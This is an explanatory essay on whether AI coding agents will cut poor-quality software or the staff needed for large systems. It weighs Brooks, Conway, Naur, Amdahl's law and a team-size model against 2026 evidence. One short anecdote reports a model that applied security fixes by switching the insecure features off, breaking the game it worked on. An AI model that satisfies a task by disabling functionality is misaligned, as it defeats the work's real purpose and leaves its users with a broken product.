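# Will AI-assisted programming reduce poor-quality software or the number of people needed to build large systems?

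## How large software is built and what makes it poor

AI-assisted programming is the use of AI models to write, change, test and check software. Programmers first used it on a large scale in 2022, to get suggestions for the next few lines of code. As of late 2026, many hand whole tasks to coding agents, AI systems that read, write, run and test code over many steps with little human input. Large systems are too big for one person to hold in mind. They typically have hundreds of thousands of lines of code or more, with users who depend on them, and have often taken hundreds of people to build. Code now takes much less work to produce, which has raised hopes that software will get better and that a few people will be able to build large systems. How much it helps with either depends on what else goes into making software.

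### One change, from request to upkeep

Suppose the customers of an online shop want to pay in instalments. Someone has to find out what they mean by that, decide how the new function will fit the existing system, work out the logic, and write it in a programming language. In *These are the days of miracle and wonder*, the software engineer Ian Cooper uses the older names for the people who do these jobs: analyst, designer, programmer and coder. In the days of punched cards, large organisations often had a programmer write a specification and a separate coder turn it into instructions for the machine. Better programming languages later let one person do both, and in many teams today the same developers do all four jobs, talking to a product manager or product owner about what customers want.

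*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how the change then moves through a platform such as GitHub, where developers keep and discuss their code. The team records the request as an "issue" and assigns it to a developer, who works on a separate branch of the code to avoid disturbing anyone else's work. The developer saves the work in "commits", small sets of edits that the team can later reverse. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Other developers review it, ask for alterations and eventually merge it. The team later packages the merged changes into a release, a numbered version for people to use.

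The inspection is called code review. Google, whose review is stricter than most companies', requires three kinds of approval for a change. A second engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone the company has certified in the programming language checks that the code follows good practice and is not needlessly complex. One reviewer can often give all three approvals. Google's engineers value checking that code is understandable more than checking that it is correct, because other people may read it hundreds of times after its author has finished with it.

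Those later readers are mostly maintaining the software. Tax rules change, a bank alters its payment service, or a customer reports that the last instalment never clears, and each event requires a new change that goes through the same process. The person who makes the change may never have met the original author. Cooper argues that only people who understand why a program is designed the way it is can keep changing it without damaging it.

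Writing code is a modest part of building large software. Fred Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) was to schedule one third of a project's time for planning, one sixth for coding, one quarter for testing the components and one quarter for testing the whole. With those proportions, eliminating coding time would shorten a project by a sixth. The rule is half a century old, and agents now help with planning and testing too, so it doesn't predict the savings in 2026. But it shows why writing code ten times faster need not produce anywhere near ten times as much finished software.

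### What counts as poor

The international standard on software quality, ISO/IEC 25010 (2023), lists nine characteristics of a good product, including performance and safety. Four failings matter most for judging the effect of AI, and a program can have any one of them without the others.

A defect is a fault that makes software behave differently from what its makers intended or its users need, as when the shop charges an instalment twice. Insecurity is a failure to keep data from people who have no right to it. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a short guide to the standard, treats security separately from function. The distinction is useful because a payment page can serve every honest customer correctly and still leak their card numbers. The difference is easy to see in AI-written code. Endor Labs tested one of the strongest models of November 2026 in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass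 and 64.8% FuncPass*, and found that 64.8% of the model's solutions worked but only 36.9% were secure. Endor Labs sells security tools and so has an interest in the subject, but it would take a large error to account for a gap of that size.

Software has low maintainability when people cannot easily understand it or change it without breaking something. Users may not notice for years. The programmer Ward Cunningham, who introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992, wrote that immature code "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer" but that too much of it makes a program "unmasterable" (reprinted in the Google column *Developer Productivity for Humans*, 2023).

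Poor fit means that software doesn't match what its users need. A hospital booking system may be accurate, secure and well organized internally, but still make a nurse click through nine screens to move an appointment. Programmers alone cannot fix this. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 7* (Lin, 2024) presents Google researchers' division of software quality into four types. According to DX's *Google's framework for defining and measuring software quality*, these researchers think engineers can influence reliability directly, whereas usefulness and ease of use also need product managers and designers.

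Fixing one problem in software can cause another. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relays a story from Jacob Sansbury, whose company runs an online game called Spawn. Sansbury's team had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, apply the fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working because the model had secured the insecure features by turning them off.

Some evidence also suggests that code quality affects how much a developer can get done. *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) followed developers over time and found that a rise in perceived code quality tended to precede a rise in perceived productivity, and not the other way round. Both measures were self-reported by developers at one company. If the finding holds more widely, a team that lets its code quality decline will eventually need more people to do the same work.

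The word "reduce" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the share of software that is poor or to the amount. Suppose 1,000 programs are in use and 400 of them are poor. Cheap coding then triples the number to 3,000 and improves the average, so that only 600 are poor. The share of poor software has halved, from 40% to 20%, but the amount has grown by half. Someone choosing a program at random is better off, though people who clean up after security breaches may be busier. Growth on this scale is plausible. Willison reports GitHub figures for October 2026 showing that merged pull requests had tripled in less than a year to 220 million a month, and that new projects had doubled to 30.3 million a month. However, those figures measure activity, and many new projects will never have a user. For most people, the share that matters is the one among the programs they use, where one bad hospital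 system outweighs ten thousand abandoned apps.

### What "people needed" means, and why people are costly to add

"The number of people needed" can refer to three quantities. The minimum team is the fewest people who can build and run a given system to a given standard. The number assigned to the system may be much higher, because managers hire ahead of need, keep cover for absences, or do not know how few people would be enough. Total employment is the number of people working on software across all systems. If employers always staffed to the minimum, and every minimum team halved while the number of systems tripled, total employment would rise by half.

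The minimum team size depends on the deadline, as Brooks's own project shows. He managed OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframe computers of the 1960s. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, including clerks and secretaries, and it took perhaps 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. Brooks then imagined a team of ten doing the same job. He assumed that each was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and that a small team gained another factor of seven by having less to communicate. He meant both figures as upper limits. Even so, the ten would have needed 5,000 ÷ (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, by which time the product might be obsolete. To finish in the four years that IBM took, they would have needed a combined factor of 125 instead of 49. Much of the case for AI is that it could raise productivity by more than Brooks thought possible.

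The obvious alternative is to add people, but Brooks explained why this helps less than expected. Every newcomer needs training in the technology, the goals and the plan, so the training work grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication can grow much faster, because any two people may need to talk to each other. Each of *n* people can pair up with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so ten times the staff brings 110 times the pairs.

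A project reaches this maximum only if every part of the work depends on every other part. Organisations stay below it by dividing the system and the staff. Ten teams of ten, with only the team leaders talking across teams, have 450 pairs inside the teams and 45 between leaders, a tenth of the maximum. This works only if each leader knows what the other teams need to hear and the boundaries between the parts are in the right places.

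Brooks's law follows from these costs: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." His example is a job of 12 person-months, planned as three people for four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the three experienced members spends the third month training them, so that month the trainer and the two newcomers spend three person-months on work that was not in the plan. Seven person-months of the planned work then remain, for five people with one month left. Dividing the job among five people instead of three also wastes some of the work already done and lengthens the testing, so the work left is substantially more than seven person-months. Brooks concludes that the project is just as late as if nobody had been added. He called the law an outrageous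 oversimplification, and large projects do add staff. In the notes to *The Mythical Man-Month*, he cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30% a year before its informal structure suffers.

### The tools, and what they can do in late 2026

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into three generations. The first, autocomplete, came into wide use with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It proposes code as the developer types, and the developer remains the author of every line. The second, agents that work alongside the developer, arrived in early 2025. Given a task in ordinary language, such an agent navigates the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and corrects its mistakes while the developer watches and approves. The third, agents that work alone, followed within months. Since May 2025, developers have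 been able to assign an issue to GitHub's agent and get back a draft pull request. The last two generations overlap, since tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

In the scheme Demirer and colleagues published in May 2026, even agents working alone go no further than the pull request, and people still assemble projects and issue releases. Some companies have since gone further. The agents at Spawn read error reports, change the live game and ship new versions every hour. Willison has trouble imagining this practice for software with higher stakes. At Anthropic, the developers of Claude Code say Claude reviews and fixes most changes at least once before a person looks at them. The company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September.

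A common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time people need for software tasks that a model completes with 50% probability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models have improved a good deal since. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a substantial step above Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, on tasks whose results a computer can check. O'Connell (2026) reports in *MirrorCode* that agents can also rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code.

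But a 50% success rate is a low standard for a payment system, and real work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. In Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), the best model succeeded 38.8% of the time on ten tasks from private company codebases, though that is a small sample and a stronger model has since appeared.

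The weakness is plainest in tasks that call for judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. When METR's staff extended their own tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), they had models design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the instalment example, agents are strongest once somebody has decided what the shop should do and written tests for it.

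### The two questions

The question about quality is whether a smaller share of the software people use will be defective, insecure, hard to maintain or badly suited to them. The answer depends largely on whether checking software becomes as cheap as writing it. Cheap checking helps only if companies spend the savings on better software rather than just more of it, and they have less reason to improve software when customers cannot easily leave. Much poor software is also old, and will stay in use unless someone can replace it safely.

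Whether AI shrinks the minimum team for a large system, and by how much, depends on why such teams are large. If they are large because there is so much code to write, agents should shrink them drastically. If they are large because many people must agree on what the system should do and understand how it works, the effect depends on whether agents can take over some of that work and whether a few people can stay in control of code they did not write. Total employment also depends on how much more software the world wants once it costs less.

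## The case that cheap coding lets small teams build large systems

People who expect small teams to build large systems think that today's teams are large mainly because people write code slowly. A company therefore hires more programmers, who need managers and meetings, and it needs many customers to pay for them all. If agents write the code, the company no longer needs most of those programmers or much of the organisation around them.

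The engineer Steve Newman argues this by analogy with factories in Second Thoughts' *Discarding the Shaft-and-Belt Model of Software Development*. A nineteenth-century factory could afford only one steam engine, which powered every machine through shafts and leather belts. Belts could not carry power far, so owners stacked the machines on several floors, even though this made the building more expensive and meant hoisting materials upstairs. Small electric motors later gave each machine its own power, and factories spread out on one floor. Newman thinks software companies are still organized around a similar constraint, the limits of human engineers. They put layers of support staff and product managers between users and developers, release changes cautiously, and keep outdated code because rebuilding it would be too big a job. He expects these practices to look ridiculous soon.

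### Fewer people to coordinate

The first gain is simpler communication. If agents let five people do the coding of fifty, the number of pairs of people who may need to talk falls from 1,225 to 10. Five people can settle a question by talking to each other, without team leaders to carry messages, and can spend the hours they save building the system.

A small team should also find it easier to keep the design consistent. Brooks argued that a system's design should come from one mind or a very few, and called the resulting consistency conceptual integrity. On a project with hundreds of programmers, the chief designer's ideas pass through many people, each of whom understands them a little differently. When agents write the code, the designers can direct the coding themselves.

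But having few designers doesn't guarantee a consistent design. Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, finds conceptual integrity much harder to keep with coding agents. Programmers used to drop an odd feature idea because it would have taken a week to build. Now that it takes an hour, they add it, and the software "grows little weird bumps". To keep its design consistent, a small team still has to turn down features it could easily build.

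### Work that never used to pay

Programmers have long known ways to make software easier to maintain, such as writing more automatic tests or refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They often skip this work because it takes too much time. Suppose tidying the online shop's payment code would take a developer 30 days and save 10 days a year afterwards. The shop would need three years to recover the time spent, and few managers will wait that long. If agents cut the job to 3 days of the developer's time, the shop would recover it in under four months.

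That calculation overstates the optimists' case, because agents also speed up the later work, even in untidy code. If the yearly saving falls from 10 days to 1, the tidying again takes three years to save as much time as it took. The case is stronger for benefits other than saved developer time, such as fewer double charges and fewer stolen card numbers, because these are worth as much as before and now take less work to achieve.

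Rewriting a whole program used to be especially hard to justify. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such projects overrun. A team estimates nine months, but the company keeps adding features to the old version, and the new one has to copy them. The team finishes after about 18 months if it is lucky, and only because managers banned new features for the last two months. A rewrite that takes days or weeks gives the old version much less time to change. Newman goes further and treats small programs as disposable. When the code gets messy, the owner tells an agent to start again.

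The same calculation applies to systems that nobody would otherwise have started. Willison reports that seven people at Anthropic built a replacement for Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Google and Meta had earlier built similar replacements for their own use.

### Narrow tools in place of giant products

Newman also thinks that many large systems need not be large. Because software is expensive to develop, a product needs many users, and those users want different things. Meeting all their needs takes a bigger team, and the company then needs even more users to pay for that team. This leads to products like Notion, a note-taking and planning program, where Newman uses 3 of the 20 items in the main menu. A tool for one person or one office needs only the functions they use. It has less code, so an agent can write and maintain all of it, and nobody has to coordinate a big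 engineering team.

This would affect a lot of programmers. Newman estimates that about half of all software engineers build internal applications for small organisations and departments, though he had two AI models research the figure.

Narrow tools cannot replace everything. One of Newman's readers objected that a company selling goods online has one website for all its customers, and asked what a custom version would be. Newman points out that small AI-written programs depend on web browsers and on data services run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which are among the largest systems. He expected professional teams to keep building these, and thought Photoshop too complex to hand over to agents. He wrote when Claude Opus 4.5 was current, and agents have improved a great deal since. Still, this part of his argument is a reason to expect fewer large systems, and doesn't show that five people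 could build one such as a browser.

### Checking the code and deciding what to build

The programmer Paul Dix thinks AI can produce highly complex software, and keep improving it until it works, "if you can build a verification system and give proper direction". In *The end of programming*, an August 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Dix discusses Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that agents translated into another programming language. The agents wrote a million lines of code and, over the next couple of months, refined it into a reliable program that runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix thinks some people underrate this because the agents could use the old version to see what the right behaviour was.

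How a team verifies its code affects how many people it needs. If people have to read every change, ten times as much code needs about ten times as much reading. An automatic test takes effort to write, but it can then check any number of attempts while a coding agent corrects its own mistakes.

But somebody has to build the checks. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one programmer replied that Bun's tests took years of programming. A team starting a new system has no such tests, and it also has to decide what they should require. Tests can't determine whether the online shop's customers want three instalments or twelve.

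Agents might take over much of the checking too. Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that they can already serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, so human review is no longer necessary. AAIF, a foundation for open AI-agent technology, disagrees, arguing that producing code now scales faster than verifying it. It cites A Place for Mom, a company that merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months with the help of a ten-stage review by several agents.

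In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss, a co-founder of the software company npm, assumes that reviewing, fixing and operating software will become as cheap as writing it. Voss expects that the whole job will then be finding out what users want, defining it precisely and making the software pleasant to use, because this work has to be done afresh for each piece of software.

If Voss is right, the size of a team will depend on how hard it is to decide what the system should do. One person with a clear idea might be enough to build a game. A hospital system has to suit surgeons, pharmacists, receptionists and auditors, who want conflicting things. Finding out what they need could take dozens of people, even if writing the code took no effort.

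### The Novelty Bottleneck model

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) expresses the case for smaller teams as a formula. It treats a job as a number of decisions, *E*. An agent can make the routine decisions alone, but people have to make the novel ones, where the agent cannot guess what they want. People also divide up the work, check it and correct it. All this human work grows in proportion to the job, so the total is *cE*, where *c* is the human work per decision. Better agents lower *c*, but a job twice as big still takes twice the human work. Liang thinks this proportional relationship is most likely to fail if agents become able to learn during a task.

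For a team of *n* people, the time to finish is

*T* = *cE*/*n* + *βn* + *γτn*

The first term is the human work, divided among the team. The second is ordinary coordination overhead, which rises with the number of colleagues each person has to keep up with. The third, Liang's addition to Brooks, reflects that agents multiply each person's output by *τ* and everyone else has to fit that output together with their own. Liang sets *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.1. One more person therefore adds 0.5 to the coordination overhead in a team without agents, where Liang omits the third term, and 1.5 in a team whose agents multiply output by ten.

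Adding people speeds up the work until one more person adds as much coordination time as they save. The fastest team therefore has *n* = √(*cE*/(*β* + *γτ*)) people. Liang calculates this size for a job of 5,000 decisions. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a team of five.

| Output per person | Human work per decision (*c*) | Fastest team | Time it takes | Time for five people |
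|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no agents) | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 1,003 |
| 2× | 0.5 | 60 | 84 | 504 |
| 5× | 0.2 | 32 | 63 | 205 |
| 10× | 0.1 | 18 | 55 | 108 |

Most of the fall from 100 people to 18 happens because people have less work to do. Even if the agents' extra output took no effort to integrate, the fastest team would shrink to 32. The minimum team for a fixed deadline shrinks further. By the formula, six people with the strongest agents would need 92 units of time, compared with 100 for a hundred people without agents.

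Liang predicts from the model that five engineers with frontier agents can match fifty without them, but did not measure any such teams. The formula gives 107.5 units for the five and 125 for the fifty. This result depends on Liang's assumption that agents remove nine tenths of the human work (*c* = 0.1). If agents removed four fifths, multiplying output by five, the five engineers would take 205 units, far more than the fifty.

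In one of Liang's simulations, human work per decision falls to 0.15 when the agent correctly infers 90% of what the person wants, and to 0.06 at 99%. By that estimate, reaching 0.1 would require an agent that infers about 95% correctly. Automatic tests can reduce the checking people have to do, but as Liang points out, knowing whether an answer is correct isn't the same as knowing the correct answer.

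The formula also assumes that everyone coordinates with everyone else. Real organisations avoid this, and agents may learn to do more of the integration, so large teams could work better than the formula implies. For a job a hundred times as big, the fastest team with the strongest agents still has 183 members, so the formula doesn't predict that a handful of people can build a system of any size.

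### The one-person company

The best-known forecast of this kind is that one person will run a billion-dollar company with no other employees. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the first year this would happen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later predicted it would happen by 2026, according to Inshorts' *Billion-dollar company with just 1 human employee coming in 2026*.

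Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, is the closest example so far of the kind of company Sam Altman bet on. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, used AI to write the company's software, make its advertisements and answer its customers, and hired only his brother. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman's prediction has come through* (2026), Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026. It doesn't quite meet the terms of Altman's bet, which was about a company's valuation and allowed no employees.

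Medvi is weak evidence about large systems. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* compares it with Hims & Hers, which had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue. But Analytics Drift notes that Medvi pays other companies to provide the doctors, pharmacies and shipping, and its headcount of two excludes their staff. A company's value is also a poor measure of how much software it had to build. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, answered Amodei by recalling that he had built a billion-dollar company with 13 people, long before coding agents existed.

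Solo founders set up a record 63% of the US corporations created through the payments company Stripe in the second quarter of 2026, according to Washinmura's *Stripe Announces New Startup Trends* (2026). Among solo firms set up in 2025, the top tenth earned 19% more early revenue than their predecessors, but the median firm earned 23% less.

### What has to be true

The argument depends on six premises. If one is only partly true, teams may still shrink, but by less than optimists expect.

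1. **Most people on large projects are there to write code, or to coordinate those who do.** Brooks's rule of thumb suggests otherwise, so agents must also take over much of the planning and testing.
2. **Checking becomes about as cheap as writing.** Voss assumes this, and Dix's argument requires a team to be able to build the checks.
3. **A few people can decide what the system should do.** They have to settle it for every kind of user, in enough detail for agents to act on.
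4. **One person can stay in control of far more code.** Willison can produce code a hundred times faster with agents but cannot keep on top of a hundred times as much, and gives this as the reason a company still needs more than one engineer.
5. **Agents work well in large, old codebases.** Success with small or new programs is not enough, because large systems need changes for years after their first release.
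6. **Systems do not grow to absorb the savings.** In Liang's model, agents that remove nine tenths of the human work save none of it if the system comes to involve ten times as many decisions.

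## The case that coordination and shared understanding set the limit

Besides writing code, people on a large project find out what users want, agree on how the parts should fit together, and learn how the existing system works. If this other work takes up most of the effort, most of the effort will remain even if AI writes all the code. The main ideas behind this opposing argument come from papers that Melvin Conway, Peter Naur and Fred Brooks published between 1968 and 1986, long before coding agents existed.

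### Essential and accidental difficulty

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of making software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties come from working out the design: what information the system holds, how it fits together, and what should happen in every case. The accidental ones come from putting that design into a form a computer can run. Brooks used "accidental" in an old sense, close to "incidental". In the online shop, deciding what to refund when a customer has paid two of three instalments and sends back half the order is essential work. Looking up the command that sends the refund to the bank is accidental.

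By 1986 programmers had already removed a lot of accidental difficulty. High-level languages, which spared them from spelling out every step the machine takes, had made them at least five times as productive by most estimates. Brooks expected smaller gains from then on, because removing accidental work can save only the time spent on it. Suppose a job takes 100 days, 60 of them spent on accidental work. A tool that removed all of it would cut the job to 40 days, making the programmer 2.5 times as productive. A tenfold gain would be possible only if at least 90 of the 100 days were accidental work, and Brooks believed the true share was far lower. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

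He gave four reasons why the essential part would stay hard. Large programs are complex because programmers merge parts that are alike, so a program grows by adding different parts rather than copies of existing ones. Programs have to conform to tax rules, bank interfaces and other systems that different people designed with no common plan. Users keep asking for changes. And nobody can draw a program the way an architect draws a floor plan, which makes it hard for one person to think about and harder for several people to discuss.

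Brooks considered AI too, and expected little from it, because the hard thing about building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". The AI he knew included expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. But he thought these could pass on the experience of the best programmers to beginners, which would matter because the gap between the best and average practice was so wide. A tool that did this would improve software even if it saved no labour.

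### How much depends on the rest of the work

Brooks's arithmetic is a case of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that a computer gains little from speeding up only part of its work. If a share *s* of a job becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If coding is 30% of the work and agents make it ten times as fast, coding takes 3% of the original time and the rest still takes 70%. The job then takes 73% as long, so the team produces 1/0.73, or about 1.37, times as much. If coding took no time, the team would produce about 1.43 times as much, so even a perfect coding agent would add little to the gain from a tenfold speedup.

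The result depends heavily on *s*, and estimates of it are far apart. The schedule in *The Mythical Man-Month* gives coding a sixth of the time. In a 1995 follow-up, *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks put accidental work at about half of the total or less. The programmer Dan Luu disagrees in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, written before coding agents existed. Accidental work had dominated every serious problem Luu had worked on, and Luu thought the essential part of one task, analysing a company's performance data, was at most 1%.

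| Share of the work that gets faster | Output if that share is ten times as fast | Output if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth (coding, in Brooks's schedule) | 1.18× | 1.2× |
| 30% (the example above) | 1.37× | 1.43× |
| Half (the most Brooks allowed for accidental work in 1995) | 1.8× | 2× |
| 90% (Brooks's condition for a tenfold gain) | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% (accidental work in Luu's data task) | 9.2× | 100× |

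None of these shares comes from timing developers. Brooks called his own figure an opinion and wrote that measurement could settle the question. The estimates also cover different things. Accidental work includes some of the debugging, so it is a broader category than coding. Luu's data task was a job for one person, and large systems involve much more. Brooks estimated that a finished product whose parts work together as a system takes about nine times as much effort as the same parts written separately for private use.

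The formula also gives a headcount. If 100 people spend 30% of their time coding and coding becomes ten times as fast, 73 people can do the same work. In practice it might take somewhat fewer, because 73 people form only about half as many pairs that must coordinate as 100 do. Cutting the team much further would take a much larger *s*. Liang predicts that five engineers with agents can match fifty without them, which would require agents to remove nine tenths of the human work. Even infinitely fast agents could do that only by taking over nine tenths of the job, which is the threshold Brooks gave.

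### Finding out what to build

Brooks thought the hardest part of building a system was deciding precisely what to build. Clients usually don't know in enough detail what they want, and often don't know which questions they need to answer. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, Berry estimates the cost of misunderstood requirements using an example told to students at the University of Waterloo. A boss orders the programmers to start coding while the boss finds out what the customer wants. When the boss comes back, the programmers have to change 10% of the code. Correcting a misunderstood requirement at that stage costs about ten times as much as writing the code correctly in the first place, so the corrections cost about as much as writing all the original code,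 and the total cost doubles.

The tenfold figure is the median of older estimates that vary widely. Berry also lists a 2016 study of an automotive project at Bosch that found a factor of about five, which would raise the cost by half instead of doubling it. He also cites research tracing 50–85% of the defects in deployed software to missing, wrong or unnecessary requirements. If that still holds, agents that turned every specification into flawless code would prevent only 15–50% of defects.

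But agents lower *C* itself. If they cut the cost of both writing and correcting code to a tenth, the impatient boss's doubled bill is still only a fifth of what careful planning used to cost. Building something based on a guess and showing it to the customer may then be the cheapest way to find out what the customer wants. Brooks thought clients could not specify a modern system correctly until they had tried some versions of it, so he recommended prototypes (rough working versions) to attack the essential difficulty.

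Berry doubts that correction will become so easy. He hypothesizes that people spend significantly more effort correcting AI-written code than their own, because they have to study unfamiliar work without knowing where the faults are. He has not tested this, and his evidence is mostly anecdotes and studies of tools from 2025 or earlier. He also assumes that people make the corrections, whereas agents now find and fix many of their own mistakes. The hypothesis is more convincing for misunderstood requirements, because someone who knows what the customer meant has to notice the mistake.

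### Systems that copy their organisations

Once several people share the work, the way they divide it affects the design. In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. If two parts of a system have to work together, the groups designing them must agree on how the parts will connect, which they cannot do if they never talk. Choosing who will work on what therefore rules out some designs before anyone has considered them.

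In Conway's neatest example, a research company had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. Five people worked on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected Conway's paper because he had not proved his thesis. According to Softpanorama, a website about computing, researchers at Harvard Business School later found strong evidence for a version of it, that teams whose members work in different places tend to build products with more separable parts.

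Conway thought two well-chosen people would design a better system than a hundred, and he blamed many bad designs on managers who hired too many people. Managers do this because missing a deadline looks worse if there was money left to hire someone, and because big budgets bring them prestige. If AI agents let a company do without those extra people, its designs should improve.

Conway thought that when a system approaches the limit of what its designer can comprehend, the designer either simplifies it or loses control by delegating. Giving parts of the work to AI agents is also delegation. Agents that work separately on the shop's payments and returns have to use the same definition of a completed sale, and someone has to make sure they do.

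### Understanding that nobody wrote down

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, rather than the code. Programmers who have this theory can relate each part of the program to the activity it supports, explain why the part is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a change. Naur held that documentation could never contain the whole theory.

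He based the argument partly on the history of one compiler. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original authors. But in several major cases they proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, even though the documentation discussed at length the features they should have used. The original authors saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original authors' help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the later programmers' additions had made it useless.

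The example matters for AI because there are usually many correct ways to make a change, but only some fit the design. Tests of what a program does can't show which ones fit.

Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up, even if it still produces useful results. New programmers can keep a program alive only by working closely with people who already understand it. He thought nobody could fully recover the theory from documents alone, and that a new team would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch.

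A single developer can hold the whole theory of a small system and needs no meetings to share it. But if that developer resigns, the program dies in Naur's sense, so an organisation that depends on a system needs at least two people who understand it, however little code is left to write.

Perhaps an agent could be that second person. Naur thought only people could hold the theory, because it depends on recognising similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, as people do with faces and tunes. Computers have since learned to recognise faces without anyone writing down the rules, so his argument no longer excludes AI, though it still counts against documentation. An agent can also read far more of a codebase in an hour than a new recruit can, but it cannot read what nobody recorded, such as why the shop's accountants once insisted on an odd rule about refunds.

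### Friction that kept people in agreement

Programmers used to have to ask colleagues about the unrecorded reasons behind code, which spread understanding through the team. *The Tower Keeps Rising* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code usually had to read it, ask questions and perhaps talk to another team that relied on it. Much of the resulting delay was waste, but these steps were also how people learned the system and discovered whether they still agreed about how it worked.

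Agents remove much of that delay and the learning that came with it. Ronacher imagines one developer asking an agent for a new way to log in, another for faster access to stored data, and a third for a rebuilt database. Each change is reasonable by itself and passes its tests, and an agent can explain any part of the code on request, so the developers never need to talk to each other. In the Bible story, the builders of Babel stop work when they lose their common language, but Ronacher worries that a software team can lose its common understanding without noticing, because the building continues.

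Others see the same change as a benefit. *Things are made by teams* (2026) describes AI as a "friction reducer" for the collaboration that large projects normally require, but acknowledges that many of the grand projects built this way have had little impact.

Ronacher gives impressions of some AI-written projects but no measurements. If he is right, a company could cut its staff and see nothing wrong for a long time, because the damage would be to maintainability. The risk is greatest for teams whose members each have their own agents. A developer working alone has no colleagues to coordinate with but can still lose track of the code. A larger team could deliberately keep some of the useful friction, for example by requiring the owner of each part to approve changes to it, as Google does, but it would lose some of the time the agents had saved.

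### Whether the limit can move

Organisations also have to change before they can benefit from new software. A hospital gains nothing from a better booking system until its managers have approved it and its staff have learned to use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. But they criticise people who end the discussion there instead of asking whether drug testing can be made faster too.

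Software teams can ask the same question about everything that Amdahl's formula holds constant. Luu argues that Brooks could not set a limit on future progress because he judged it by the tools and problems he could imagine in 1986. One of Luu's examples is Windows 2000, which Microsoft built with a team of 5,000, including 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers. On a good day the whole team could merge only 100 changes, because its tools could not properly combine work on such a large codebase. A manager could easily have mistaken this slow pace for an unavoidable result of coordinating thousands of people. Luu thinks better tools and faster machines could have made the work at least ten times as fast.

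Agents are now moving into work that Brooks counted as essential. They propose designs, explain unfamiliar code and review changes, so *s* is growing. Amdahl's formula extends to several stages if we divide each stage's share of the time by its speed-up and add the results. Brooks's schedule gives planning a third of the time, coding a sixth and testing half. If agents make only coding ten times as fast, the project takes 85% of the original time. If they also make testing five times as fast, it takes 45%, and the team gets 2.2 times as much done. If they double the speed of planning as well, it takes 28%, and the team gets 3.5 times as much done. These speed-ups are invented, but they illustrate how much more a team can gain when agents do more than write code.

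The remaining work can also grow. Liang's model already includes the work of fitting the extra output together. If Ronacher is right, people also have to set aside time to learn what they used to pick up while making changes themselves.

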